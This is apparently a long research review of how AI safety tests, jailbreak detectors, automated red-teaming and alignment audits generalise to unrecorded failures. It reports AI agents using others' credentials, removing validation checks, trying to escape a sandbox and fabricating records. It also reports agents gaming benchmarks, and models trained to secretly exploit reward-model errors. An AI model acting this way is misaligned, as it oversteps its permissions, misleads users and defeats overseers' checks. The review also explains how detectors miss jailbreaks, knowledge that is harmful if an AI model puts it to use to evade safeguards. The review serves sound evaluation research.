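Results from tests that leave out whole attack families range from almost perfect to zero. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports results at the top of that range for four families of attacks that try to extract the hidden instructions a developer gives an AI system. It trained a detector on three families and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. Mean recall on the missing family was 99.98%, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, so this is good evidence about new techniques for one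 known harm, but not about other harms.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a similar result for a defence that adjusts selected parts of a language model so that it rejects attacks. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on harmful requests in plain language, and 96.6% when also trained on two kinds of jailbreak. Jailbreaks are often plain harmful requests in disguise, so a defence that responds to the underlying request may not need training on the disguise.

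Other guard models perform less well on disguised prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a test in which LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, blocked 72% of 100 unsafe prompts written in plain language. Its performance dropped substantially when the researchers rewrote each prompt with three jailbreak techniques that were absent from its training.

An average detection rate can hide a complete failure on one type of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports tests of a fast prompt classifier on three unfamiliar attack families. At its default threshold, the classifier caught every example of two families and none of the third, for a mean of 67%.

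The same tests show how designers' knowledge of an attack family can raise recall on it even when the classifier never trained on it. Lowering the threshold brought recall on the third family to 100%, without false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, but someone choosing a threshold before seeing those attacks would not have known how far to lower it. One of the other two families consisted of encoded harmful requests. The classifier caught all of them because its designers had added a step that decodes such text first. Without that step, recall was 7%.

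The boundaries between families are another source of leakage, especially when analysts draw them after seeing all the data. *Beyond AUROC* lists 12 jailbreak families, and three of them apply the same persuasion technique with different text generators. Leaving out one of the three would keep two very similar families in the training data. In Fomin's experiments, two of the datasets consist of direct harmful requests and closely resemble each other in the model's internal activity. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin left them out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in outside material, removing the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by only about a point. The way analysts draw families can therefore change the result a great deal or hardly at all, and they have to test it to find out.

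### Training on the past and testing on the future

A split by date is closer to a developer's real situation, since new attacks arrive in no particular order and without family labels. The most detailed study is *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset covers ten months, from February to December 2023, and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, the latter from real conversations with a chatbot.

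About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site and found 76 usable jailbreak texts. For each day they drew ten at random, half according to total votes, to imitate a novice, and half according to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate someone following the trend. They took another 900 or so from forums and other sites, after checking labels that had proved unreliable. Nearly every jailbreak was a general-purpose text with no harmful request, so the researchers gave each one a different request.

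Researchers trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. With false alarms limited to 0.1% of harmless prompts, its recall on jailbreaks (the true-positive rate) fell from 99.8% to 94.5% by the final month. It missed about one jailbreak in 500 at first and about one in 18 by the end.

Retraining almost eliminated the decline. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on its own labels. Its true-positive rate over the whole period was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt gave the same rate. In the final month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

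The method depends on having enough labelled data at the start. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, and a looser false-alarm limit of 0.3%, weekly retraining reached 97.3% using the detector's own labels and 99.8% using correct labels. Monthly retraining on the detector's own labels reached 95.6%, barely better than the 95.5% of a detector that was never retrained. A detector that misses a new attack labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

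A fall of about five points over most of a year seems to weaken the worry that old findings are of little use in predicting new ones. It is evidence that one common kind of attack changed slowly in 2023, when people were still inventing and sharing new jailbreaks. A developer facing mostly that kind of attack could reasonably expect a detector to stay useful for months.

But the later jailbreaks in the dataset are probably less novel than their dates suggest. Most of the jailbreaks are drawn repeatedly from the 76 texts, and a text that was popular in spring can still turn up in December. Suppose the detector still missed only 0.2% of old texts in the final month. If half of that month's jailbreaks used new texts, the detector would have caught about 89% of the new ones. If only a tenth did, it would have caught about 47%. The overall rate that Piet and colleagues report is consistent with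 both cases.

The researchers also restricted the study to human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message and can carry any harmful request. They excluded attackers who know about the detector and adapt to it. They note that attacks outside this scope might change at a different pace. Later data may also have leaked into the detector's training, because the detector started from Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024 and whose original training data could have included jailbreaks that circulated in late 2023.

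Piet and colleagues provide the clearest sign of what happens outside those limits. They tested the regularly retrained detector, whose performance had barely declined over ten months, on two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful output, the detector caught 10% from one family and 14% from the other.

For such cases they built a second system that doesn't rely on what an attack looks like. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the harmful request from the text around it. It then puts ten other harmful requests into that text, one at a time, and tries each version on a model. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the text is probably a general-purpose jailbreak. The system caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two unseen families. On the main dataset it caught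 95.9% of successful jailbreaks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The retrained detector did better on that dataset.

This second system can detect an unfamiliar technique if it produces a known kind of harmful answer. The system relies on an existing tool to detect harmful answers and on a fixed list of harmful requests. It would miss a new kind of harm at the first step if the tool couldn't detect it.

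Some earlier work focused on reacting quickly to new attacks rather than predicting them. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) trained a guard model on a few examples of a new jailbreak and automatically generated variations of them. This substantially reduced the success of both similar and less similar jailbreaks, and only modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. *AdaptiveGuard* later proposed similar continual updates. Both approaches depend on a person or system noticing the first examples. They can therefore shorten the time for which a new attack works, but they don't show that a frozen suite would have caught it.

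### Findings from another team

Two teams can test the same model in the same month and produce quite different findings. In Fomin's experiments, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was left out. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so the category label alone would not have predicted the difference.

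*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. Every model did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. The researchers suspect that some models had fitted the public benchmarks too closely or had seen them in training, a risk that leads some testers to keep their prompts hidden. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations because a single group wrote all 145.

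Testing on several outside sources makes the result depend less on one group's habits. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes an ordinary split of the data and a second split that uses four sources of jailbreaks for training and five others, with different phrasing and structure, for testing.

A developer with two red teams can run this kind of test on its own suite. In the earlier example, team A found 30 failure classes and team B found 24, of which 18 were also on A's list. Suppose a suite built from A's findings flags all 18 shared classes and one of the six that only B found. Its recall per class is 19/24 (79%) on all of B's findings, but 1/6 (17%) on the classes that were new to it. The developer learns much more by reporting the two figures separately, as Lippmann and colleagues did. Six classes is a tiny sample, though, and even those are informative only if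 B worked independently of A.

### Tests built on one set of models and run on another

Splitting by model matters most to a developer that wants to reuse its tests on the next release. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) developed a method for building reusable tests. They used existing automated attacks to turn 200 harmful goals from HarmBench into a large pool of prompts. They tried the prompts on four small development models and kept the 500 that worked on the most models. They then ran those 500 on models that had not been used in the selection, including newer, larger and more specialised ones.

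The selected single-message prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across ten held-out models, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool and 18.4% for the original HarmBench requests. Prompts that work against several models therefore tend to work against others too, which supports reusing tests on later models.

Related models share training methods and data, so the test's success against a model could have depended on having a related model in the development set. Zhang and colleagues checked this by removing the two Llama models from the development set and rebuilding the test. Its success rate against a larger Llama model fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing the Gemma model lowered the rate against a larger Gemma model from 90.2% to 88.6%. In the full test, only 7% of the prompts succeeded against one variant of Llama 3. This low rate could mean that the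 model is safer or that breaking it takes different attacks.

Choosing the most successful prompts also narrowed the test. The 500 prompts with the 81.8% success rate covered only 77.5% of the 200 harmful goals, leaving 45 with no prompt. Selecting prompts for each goal in turn covered all 200 but lowered the success rate to 73.3%. The same trade-off exists between recall per finding and recall per class.

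None of these results involves discovering a new failure class. Zhang and colleagues fixed the harmful goals and attack methods in advance, and the grader checked whether each attack had achieved one of those goals. A newer model might mislead users about finished work or misuse a tool that the older models never had, and the test would have no prompt for it. New attack methods and harms are easy to add to the test, but someone has to think of them first. Zhang and colleagues say their method doesn't replace red-teaming by people or automated systems.

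A detection method that catches held-out attacks on one language model can miss the same attacks on another. Fomin's classifiers use a language model's internal activity, so each language model needs its own. When one dataset of attacks on tool-using agents was left out of training, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those attacks and the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Someone already knew about the hidden failures

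All five splits can hold back only findings that somebody had already noticed and could describe. The four attacks that Lincoln Laboratory invented come closest to an exception, since no participant had seen them before. But the people who wrote them knew what each would do and when it would run, so they could count every miss. That count isn't possible for a deployed AI system, because nobody has a full list of its failures.

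Testers are also more likely to find the easier failures, which can make a held-out score too optimistic. In the earlier example, a model had 18 easy failure classes and 120 hard ones, and a team found all 18 easy classes and 12 of the hard ones. Suppose the developer hides each of these 30 classes in turn and rebuilds the suite without it, and the rebuilt suites catch every hidden class that is easy but none that are hard. Recall on the hidden classes would be 18/30, or 60%. Across all 138 classes, including the 108 that the team never found, recall would be 13%.

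## Human testers, automated attackers and auditor agents compared

Finding unrecorded failures requires a search by people, by programs that try thousands of prompts, or by auditor agents. Most studies that compare these searchers count how often each one reaches a stated goal. A searcher can do very well on that count without finding a new failure class.

### Puzzles with a known answer

The security firm Dreadnode runs a free website called Crucible, where anyone can try to break protected language models. In a typical puzzle, the model has a secret it is instructed not to reveal, and the site automatically checks whether a user has extracted it. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025.

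Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation was rare, used in 347 of about 6,600 user-puzzle pairs. The 69.5% figure combines 187 pairs in which the user also worked by hand, with a success rate of 63.1%, and 160 that were fully automated, with a success rate of 76.9%.

Much of the gap may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. The number of requests was also the strongest signal in the classifier that helped label sessions as automated, so the label partly reflects session length. On the hardest puzzle, 0.03% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 0.2% of the time, and a session of 472 attempts about 13% of the time. Skill probably matters too,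 since someone who can write an attack script is likely to know more about language models than the average visitor.

Successful manual work looked much faster than automated work, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, but the two medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They warn against reading much into the difference, because people rarely write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. They suggest that people make creative leaps while programs search systematically, but the times for individual puzzles don't fit this explanation neatly. On one puzzle that they class as systematic exploration, manual solvers were 6.7 times as fast. Some of the other comparisons rest on one or two automated solutions.

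We would learn little about new failure classes from even a perfectly controlled version of this contest, because the puzzle designers chose every goal in advance. If a user noticed the model inventing a refund policy while trying to extract the secret, the site would record a failed attempt.

Dreadnode has since automated more of the work. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes how one operator used the company's agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The agent saves a lot of labour by choosing the attack strategies, scoring the results and sorting them into risk categories. But the operator still supplies the goals, in plain language, and the categories come from lists that have already been published.

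### Searching a list and adding to it

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that results like Mulla and colleagues' do not show that human red-teamers are becoming dispensable, though some readers take them that way. Every benchmark fixes a list of harms, attack types and settings. A better search covers the list more thoroughly, but it cannot show that the list is incomplete. For example, if English speakers wrote the list of harms for English-speaking countries, testing with a stronger program will not reveal that other countries are missing.

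Gaikwad would therefore score searchers on two measures. The first is how efficiently they search within the stated list, where he accepts that automation is the right tool. The second is how fast they find categories of harm that nobody had catalogued. In the earlier example, a team's 400 successful attacks fell into 30 failure classes. A program that added 500 more attacks in the same 30 classes would score very well on the first measure and zero on the second. A person who added three attacks, one of them in a 31st class, would score poorly on the first but well on the second. Mulla and colleagues' figures measure only efficiency within the list, whereas human challenges run after a suite is frozen can provide evidence about the discovery of new categories.

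He draws on two histories, one from cryptography and one from medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered new classes of attack, such as recovering a key by measuring the time or electric current that a calculation uses. Decades of improvement in automated codebreaking had produced none of them. In the medical case, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

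The histories are suggestive, but Gaikwad picked them because they fit, and he would not have included a case in which insiders spotted their own omission. He also notes that researchers had documented the oximeter effect years earlier and nobody fixed the devices. That was partly a failure to act on a known finding.

Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and sent the English and translated versions to Llama-3.1-8B. A small guard model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. He then dropped 25 copyright requests because the model could recite song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba, which is a difference in ability rather than safety. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of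 35 out of 375 (9.3%). Requests that included background text produced 24 unsafe answers out of 125, compared with 11 out of 250 for plain requests.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would occur 0.13% of the time if the true rates were equal. His test treats the five translations of a request as independent, which they aren't. But even if the five languages together carried no more information than one, seven unsafe answers in 75 against none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

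The labels are less reliable. Yoruba's 24% rate on requests with background text comes from six answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. The experiment covers a single model, and Gaikwad calls it an existence proof that cannot separate clumsy translation from guard-model errors, limited training data or cultural framing. Refusals held up well in the languages that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, so the choice of languages probably matters a lot.

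The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test for new failure classes, because all 75 requests came from HarmBench's own list. The model was producing known harms in response to translations of known requests, which is the smallest of the four degrees of novelty. Software did all the translating, asking and grading in about two hours on one computer. The result supports the claim that an automated search finds more once a person has decided to widen it, but it doesn't show that the list lacks a category. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark Gaikwad cites, comes closer to showing this because 155 African specialists wrote the queries behind it rather than translating existing ones. It suggests that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

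Gaikwad accepts that developers hear about missing harms after release and add them. He thinks this may explain why his rates are so far below the 79% that other researchers reported for GPT-4 in 2023, although the two studies tested different models. But he doubts that all such harms get reported, because incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A developer may never hear about harms to people whom those outlets don't cover.

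Gaikwad names three results that would count against him:

- An automated attacker confined to an English-centred list brings up harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread at random across languages and countries.
- Incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers absorb non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

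His own experiment is an initial test of the second. The first would be the most useful for judging automation, but it depends heavily on the word "confined". A human working through a fixed checklist is confined in the same way, while a language model asked to propose missing categories is not. His argument is therefore much stronger against fixed lists than against automated searchers in general.

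### Automated systems that claim variety or novelty

Some automated systems aim for variety. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the bank Capital One. It starts from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. An earlier system, WildTeaming, combined these at random, while the new one learns which combinations to try.

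On each trial the system draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed, with some randomness so the system keeps exploring. An attacker model writes an attack from the best-scoring combination. The target model answers, a judge model marks the answer safe or unsafe, and the network updates its predictions. The system never reuses a combination that has already worked. One setting controls whether it explores widely or concentrates on what succeeds. The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B.

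| How the system chose combinations | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| By learning, exploring widely | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| By learning, concentrating on successes | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

Concentrating on successes produced five times as many successful attacks but only 1.2 times as many different harmful requests. A developer who counted only successful attacks would greatly overestimate how much the search's coverage had grown.

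Even the wide setting stayed within known categories. Zymet and colleagues grouped its successful requests into 14 topics and its tactics into nine families, and note that both reflect the categories in the source collection. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* also describes the result as a more efficient search of known classes. This suits one stated aim, which was to give safety teams a system that reliably covers every documented area. But the 1,552 varied successes provide no evidence about classes missing from the collection.

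A comparison on HarmBench shows how a fixed set of goals can favour this kind of system. The Capital One system found a working attack on Llama-3-70B for 93.4% of HarmBench's harmful behaviours. AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own tactics by trial and error, reached 67.2%, according to an earlier paper. Zymet and colleagues still consider AutoDAN-Turbo valuable because it may learn tactics that are new to red-teaming. The benchmark doesn't measure that, since it counts only how many of its listed behaviours a system can produce.

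*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from hand-picked example prompts, has a language model write more, and then repeatedly alters the most promising ones. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the system found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 of which the researchers call novel attack patterns. Three human experts with the same number of queries found 12 vulnerabilities in all, and the best of the other automated methods found 23.

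"Novel" here means far from the starting examples, from the patterns in public benchmarks and from known families of attack. This is a reasonable definition of a new technique, but it can't identify a new failure class, because the researchers fixed six categories before they began, including deception, leaks of private data and misuse of tools. A response counts as a vulnerability only if it scores above a threshold in one of the six, so all 12 novel patterns necessarily fall within them. The researchers acknowledge that their taxonomy is deliberately narrow.

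The scoring makes unfamiliar failures even harder to detect. One of its three parts checks for telltale words, and another measures how closely a response resembles reference examples of known failures. Only the third, which flags oddities such as unusual length or inconsistency, could easily pick up a failure unlike the examples. When the researchers removed the hand-picked starting prompts, the number of novel patterns fell from 12 to 6, so about half of the novel patterns depended on human input.

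Wei and colleagues also report that their system kept finding novel vulnerabilities late in a 20-hour run, after the other methods had levelled off, but their tests of different prompt limits suggest that the late gains were small. Raising the limit from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 increased the number of vulnerabilities found from 47 to 49 and left the number of novel patterns at 12. With no limit, the system found 52 vulnerabilities and 13 novel patterns.

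Equal numbers of queries may also disadvantage the human experts, because a program can quickly try a thousand small variations, while a person can spend an hour deciding what to ask. The comparison shows which method finds more confirmed vulnerabilities per query, within six headings and mainly on one model. It does not show whether the experts, without the headings, would have reported something that the scoring had no way to count.

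### When refusal is the wrong thing to count

A list can also be incomplete because its grading rule counts a harmful response as a success. Anthropic's recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), describe the task of a safety evaluation as determining whether a model did the right thing with a given input. Many suites use the simpler test of whether it refused.

A model that refuses every question mentioning suicide could score very well on refusals while leaving someone in danger without a sympathetic reply or a route to human help, according to Business Standard's account of the recommendations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that in a crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". More searching would not reveal this failure on a test that marks refusals as passes. The scoring rule has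 to change, so Anthropic wants psychologists, biologists and other specialists to help define a good answer before scoring begins.

Anthropic also criticises tests that consist of a single message. In its example, a user seems to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, but the questions gradually turn into preparations for a romance scam, even though each can look harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, and failing the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. This lets an automated search find failures that a fixed list of prompts cannot, although a person still writes the starting scenario and the standard for a bad reply.

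*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested leading commercial models for the network company Cisco, provides independent evidence that longer conversations matter. According to Cybersecurity Dive, single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time across the 15 models, and multi-message attacks between 8% and 88%. Combining the two kinds of test also produced a different ranking of the models and a different pattern of failures than either kind alone. A suite with perfect recall on single-message findings would therefore have been misleading about which model was safest.

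The gap can be larger when a model can act as well as talk. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses 2,304 prompts to compare what models say with what they do through software tools. Models often refused an unsafe request in conversation but carried it out when they had a tool available. In the worst cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused. The refusal rate in conversation was a poor guide to safety with tools. A developer that adds tools to a chatbot and keeps its old refusal tests could miss most of these failures, even though the tests already include the requests.

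Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing, makes several of the same points. It recommends variation by region and language, including slang and local norms, which is close to what Gaikwad wants. It also recommends checking AI graders against human experts. These measures widen a test, but each addresses a gap Anthropic already knew about.

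### Failures planted for others to find

Researchers can plant a failure in a model to measure how well people or programs find failures they haven't been told about. They train the model to have a hidden behaviour, often train it to deny having it, and give it to testers who don't know what the behaviour is. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count misses, as Lincoln Laboratory could with the attacks it invented in 1998.

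Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers to imitate human preferences but sometimes makes mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a language model about a list of invented reward-model mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed mistake was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. The model also began to exploit mistakes on the list that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had picked up a general aim of pleasing the reward model.

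Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing the aim or how the training had worked. Three teams, which had access to the model's internal workings and training data, found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result should concern outside testers, who usually have the same access as the fourth team.

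Anthropic later gave the problem to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) reports that an agent working alone identified the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but something would still have to pick the right explanation from among about nine wrong ones. The developer of an ordinary model would have to do this without a known answer to check against.

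A second agent in the same work had the easier task of building a test from a description of a behaviour. The test had to distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it, and the agent succeeded 88% of the time. A third agent held many exploratory conversations at once and found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted through written instructions to the model. The tasks differ too much to compare strictly, but the contrast between 88% and 13% fits the rest of the evidence. Current agents are much better at turning a described failure into a test than at working out what is wrong when nobody has described it.

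AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, extends the method to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and does not confess when asked. How easily an agent found the behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Agents found it more easily in models that learned it from invented documents than in models that learned it from example conversations, and stronger training against confessing made it harder to find. Some tools that worked well when tested separately did not help an agent that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

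These results make it risky to apply any success rate on planted behaviours to natural failures. Planted behaviours may be easier to find for several reasons. The searchers usually know that something is there, so they keep looking. A designer tends to plant one coherent behaviour that can be described in a sentence. The designer also has to include enough of it in training for the model to learn it, which can leave traces. A natural failure may be a loose collection of bad habits that appear only when a task runs for hours.

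In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find. The model has often been trained to hide them, whereas anyone who happens to give the model the right task can see many natural failures. A planted behaviour can also be arbitrary. Nobody has a particular reason to ask about chocolate, but an engineer who knows that training rewards finished work has good reason to check whether the model falsely claims to have finished. There is no obvious way to tell which effects are stronger.

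Planting also limits a benchmark to failures that someone has already thought of. AuditBench, with its 14 planted behaviours, therefore measures how well searchers find failures that its designers know about but the searchers don't.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment "somewhat unlikely" in the models it covers. It lists as a limitation that misalignment confined to particular situations may be harder to find than the company expects.

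### What OpenAI's auditor agents found

OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing power to explore how ordinary models, with no planted flaws, might misbehave. An agent sets up a task, watches what the model does, then changes the task or its surroundings and tries again. The narrowest form of Gaikwad's objection doesn't apply because the agent isn't restricted to a fixed list of prompts.

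By December 2026, OpenAI had disclosed four kinds of behaviour that the agents had found. Models used other people's credentials to complete tasks. They removed validation checks that blocked their progress. They tried to escape a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, to recover lost data. They also made up replacement records without telling the user.

Whether these four behaviours are new failure classes depends on how broadly the classes are defined. OpenAI already tested whether agents exceed their permissions and whether they mislead users about obstacles, and all four fit fairly well under one or the other. Under narrower definitions, fabricating records to cover a loss is different from overstating progress, and a test for one could easily miss the other. OpenAI says that some audits have exposed gaps in its test suite, which is better evidence of novelty than how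 the behaviours are classified. It does not say how many of the findings its existing tests would have caught, and without that number nobody can compare the auditors with the suite.

OpenAI gives no frequencies for the four behaviours, and the search could not have produced meaningful ones. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 versions of a task. The model behaves well in the first 990, but the auditor learns from them which details matter, and the model then misbehaves in eight of the last ten. The failure rate is 0.8% over the whole search and 80% over the last ten versions. Neither figure estimates how often users would see the behaviour, because the auditor chose each version based on the results of earlier ones. A different auditor, or the same one with twice the computing power, would get different figures from the same model.

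In a summer study, Anthropic (2026) used controlled simulations to look for serious misbehaviour by AI agents from six developers. Searches of this kind can show that a behaviour is possible, but they can mislead about how common it is. An auditor may build a situation that no user will ever meet, which can make the behaviour seem more common than it is. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use, which can make the behaviour seem rarer. Anthropic has therefore had to revise Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests.

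The fixed tests that OpenAI builds from auditors' findings measure failure rates only for the tasks they contain. Estimating rates in real use requires monitoring that use or replaying past conversations with the new model. But some serious failures are too rare to show up in routine traffic, which is one reason OpenAI uses auditors.

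## What happens when models and suites are tuned to old findings

Once a failure has a test, a developer can work on the model until the failure becomes rare and the score improves. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it, which implies that the score on an evaluation suite will improve more than the model does.

### How tuning can overstate an improvement

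Suppose an AI system fails in 2.5% of uses. Red-teamers have recorded the kinds of failure that occur in 2% of uses, and nobody has recorded the kinds that occur in the other 0.5%. The developer trains the next version against its test suite until the recorded kinds occur in 0.1% of uses, while the unrecorded kinds stay at 0.5%.

The suite shows a twentyfold gain, but the true failure rate has fallen from 2.5% to 0.6%, or about fourfold. That would still mean 19,000 fewer failures per million uses. But recorded kinds of failure made up 80% of all failures before the work and 17% afterwards. The suite's recall on past findings, measured on the old model, hasn't changed. Even if the developer eliminated every recorded kind of failure, the true rate would still be 0.5%.

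The example assumes that the training does not affect unrecorded failures. If it also halved them, the true rate would fall to 0.35%, about a sevenfold improvement. If it doubled them, the true rate would be 1.1%, only about a twofold improvement. The overall benefit therefore depends heavily on how a fix affects failures outside the suite.

The score can diverge from the true failure rate in four ways. Developers can train models against the suite or choose between models by their scores. They can also fix a recorded example without fixing its cause. Suite builders can raise the suite's recall by adding near-copies of known cases. Finally, a model may recognise the test and behave differently.

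### Training and choosing models by their scores

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents did this kind of tuning on purpose. Each agent tried to reduce one of ten known failures, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, in a small open model. It proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five benchmarks, and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

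The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test examples. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept another benchmark hidden. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then tested selected methods with Petri, in which one model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. The methods reduced nearly every failure there too, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

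This is good evidence that tuning to known failures can improve behaviour beyond the tests themselves. But Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the ones the agents optimised. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so they would not use one to check a fix for the other. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was just a different set of games from a benchmark the agents had worked on. In the example above, the results concern the 2% of uses with recorded kinds of failure and do not show what happens to the other 0.5%.

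Choosing the best of many models inflates its score even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose 150 versions of a model each fail on 10% of prompts, and each takes a 200-prompt test with independent results. On average, the best will fail on only about 5% of the test, by luck. The experiment had similar numbers, with about 200 examples in a typical benchmark and roughly 150 scored methods per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the winning scores upwards.

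Some agents exploited chance variation in scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. In ten cases, the agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The researchers also checked whether higher benchmark scores went with better behaviour in audits. For two failures, they picked methods from different points in the ranking and audited each one 100 times. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

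| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Goodhart's law would predict this pattern, but four methods per failure are too few to establish it. Chen and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The small models may already have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them, or the gains may be continuing more slowly. The lowest-ranked method for deception is a clearer warning, because it slightly improved the benchmark score but left the model worse in audits than before training.

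### Fixing the example or the cause

A developer who finds that a model lies when users pressure it could train the model to ignore pushy text. The model would then answer the recorded prompts correctly, but it might also ignore ordinary instructions, such as a request for a short answer. The agents' best method for reducing deception avoids this by using pairs of training examples that differ only in whether a statement is true. The model has to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything.

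Fixes aimed at a single benchmark often miss the cause of the failure. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had never worked on, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The researchers repeated the test with three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

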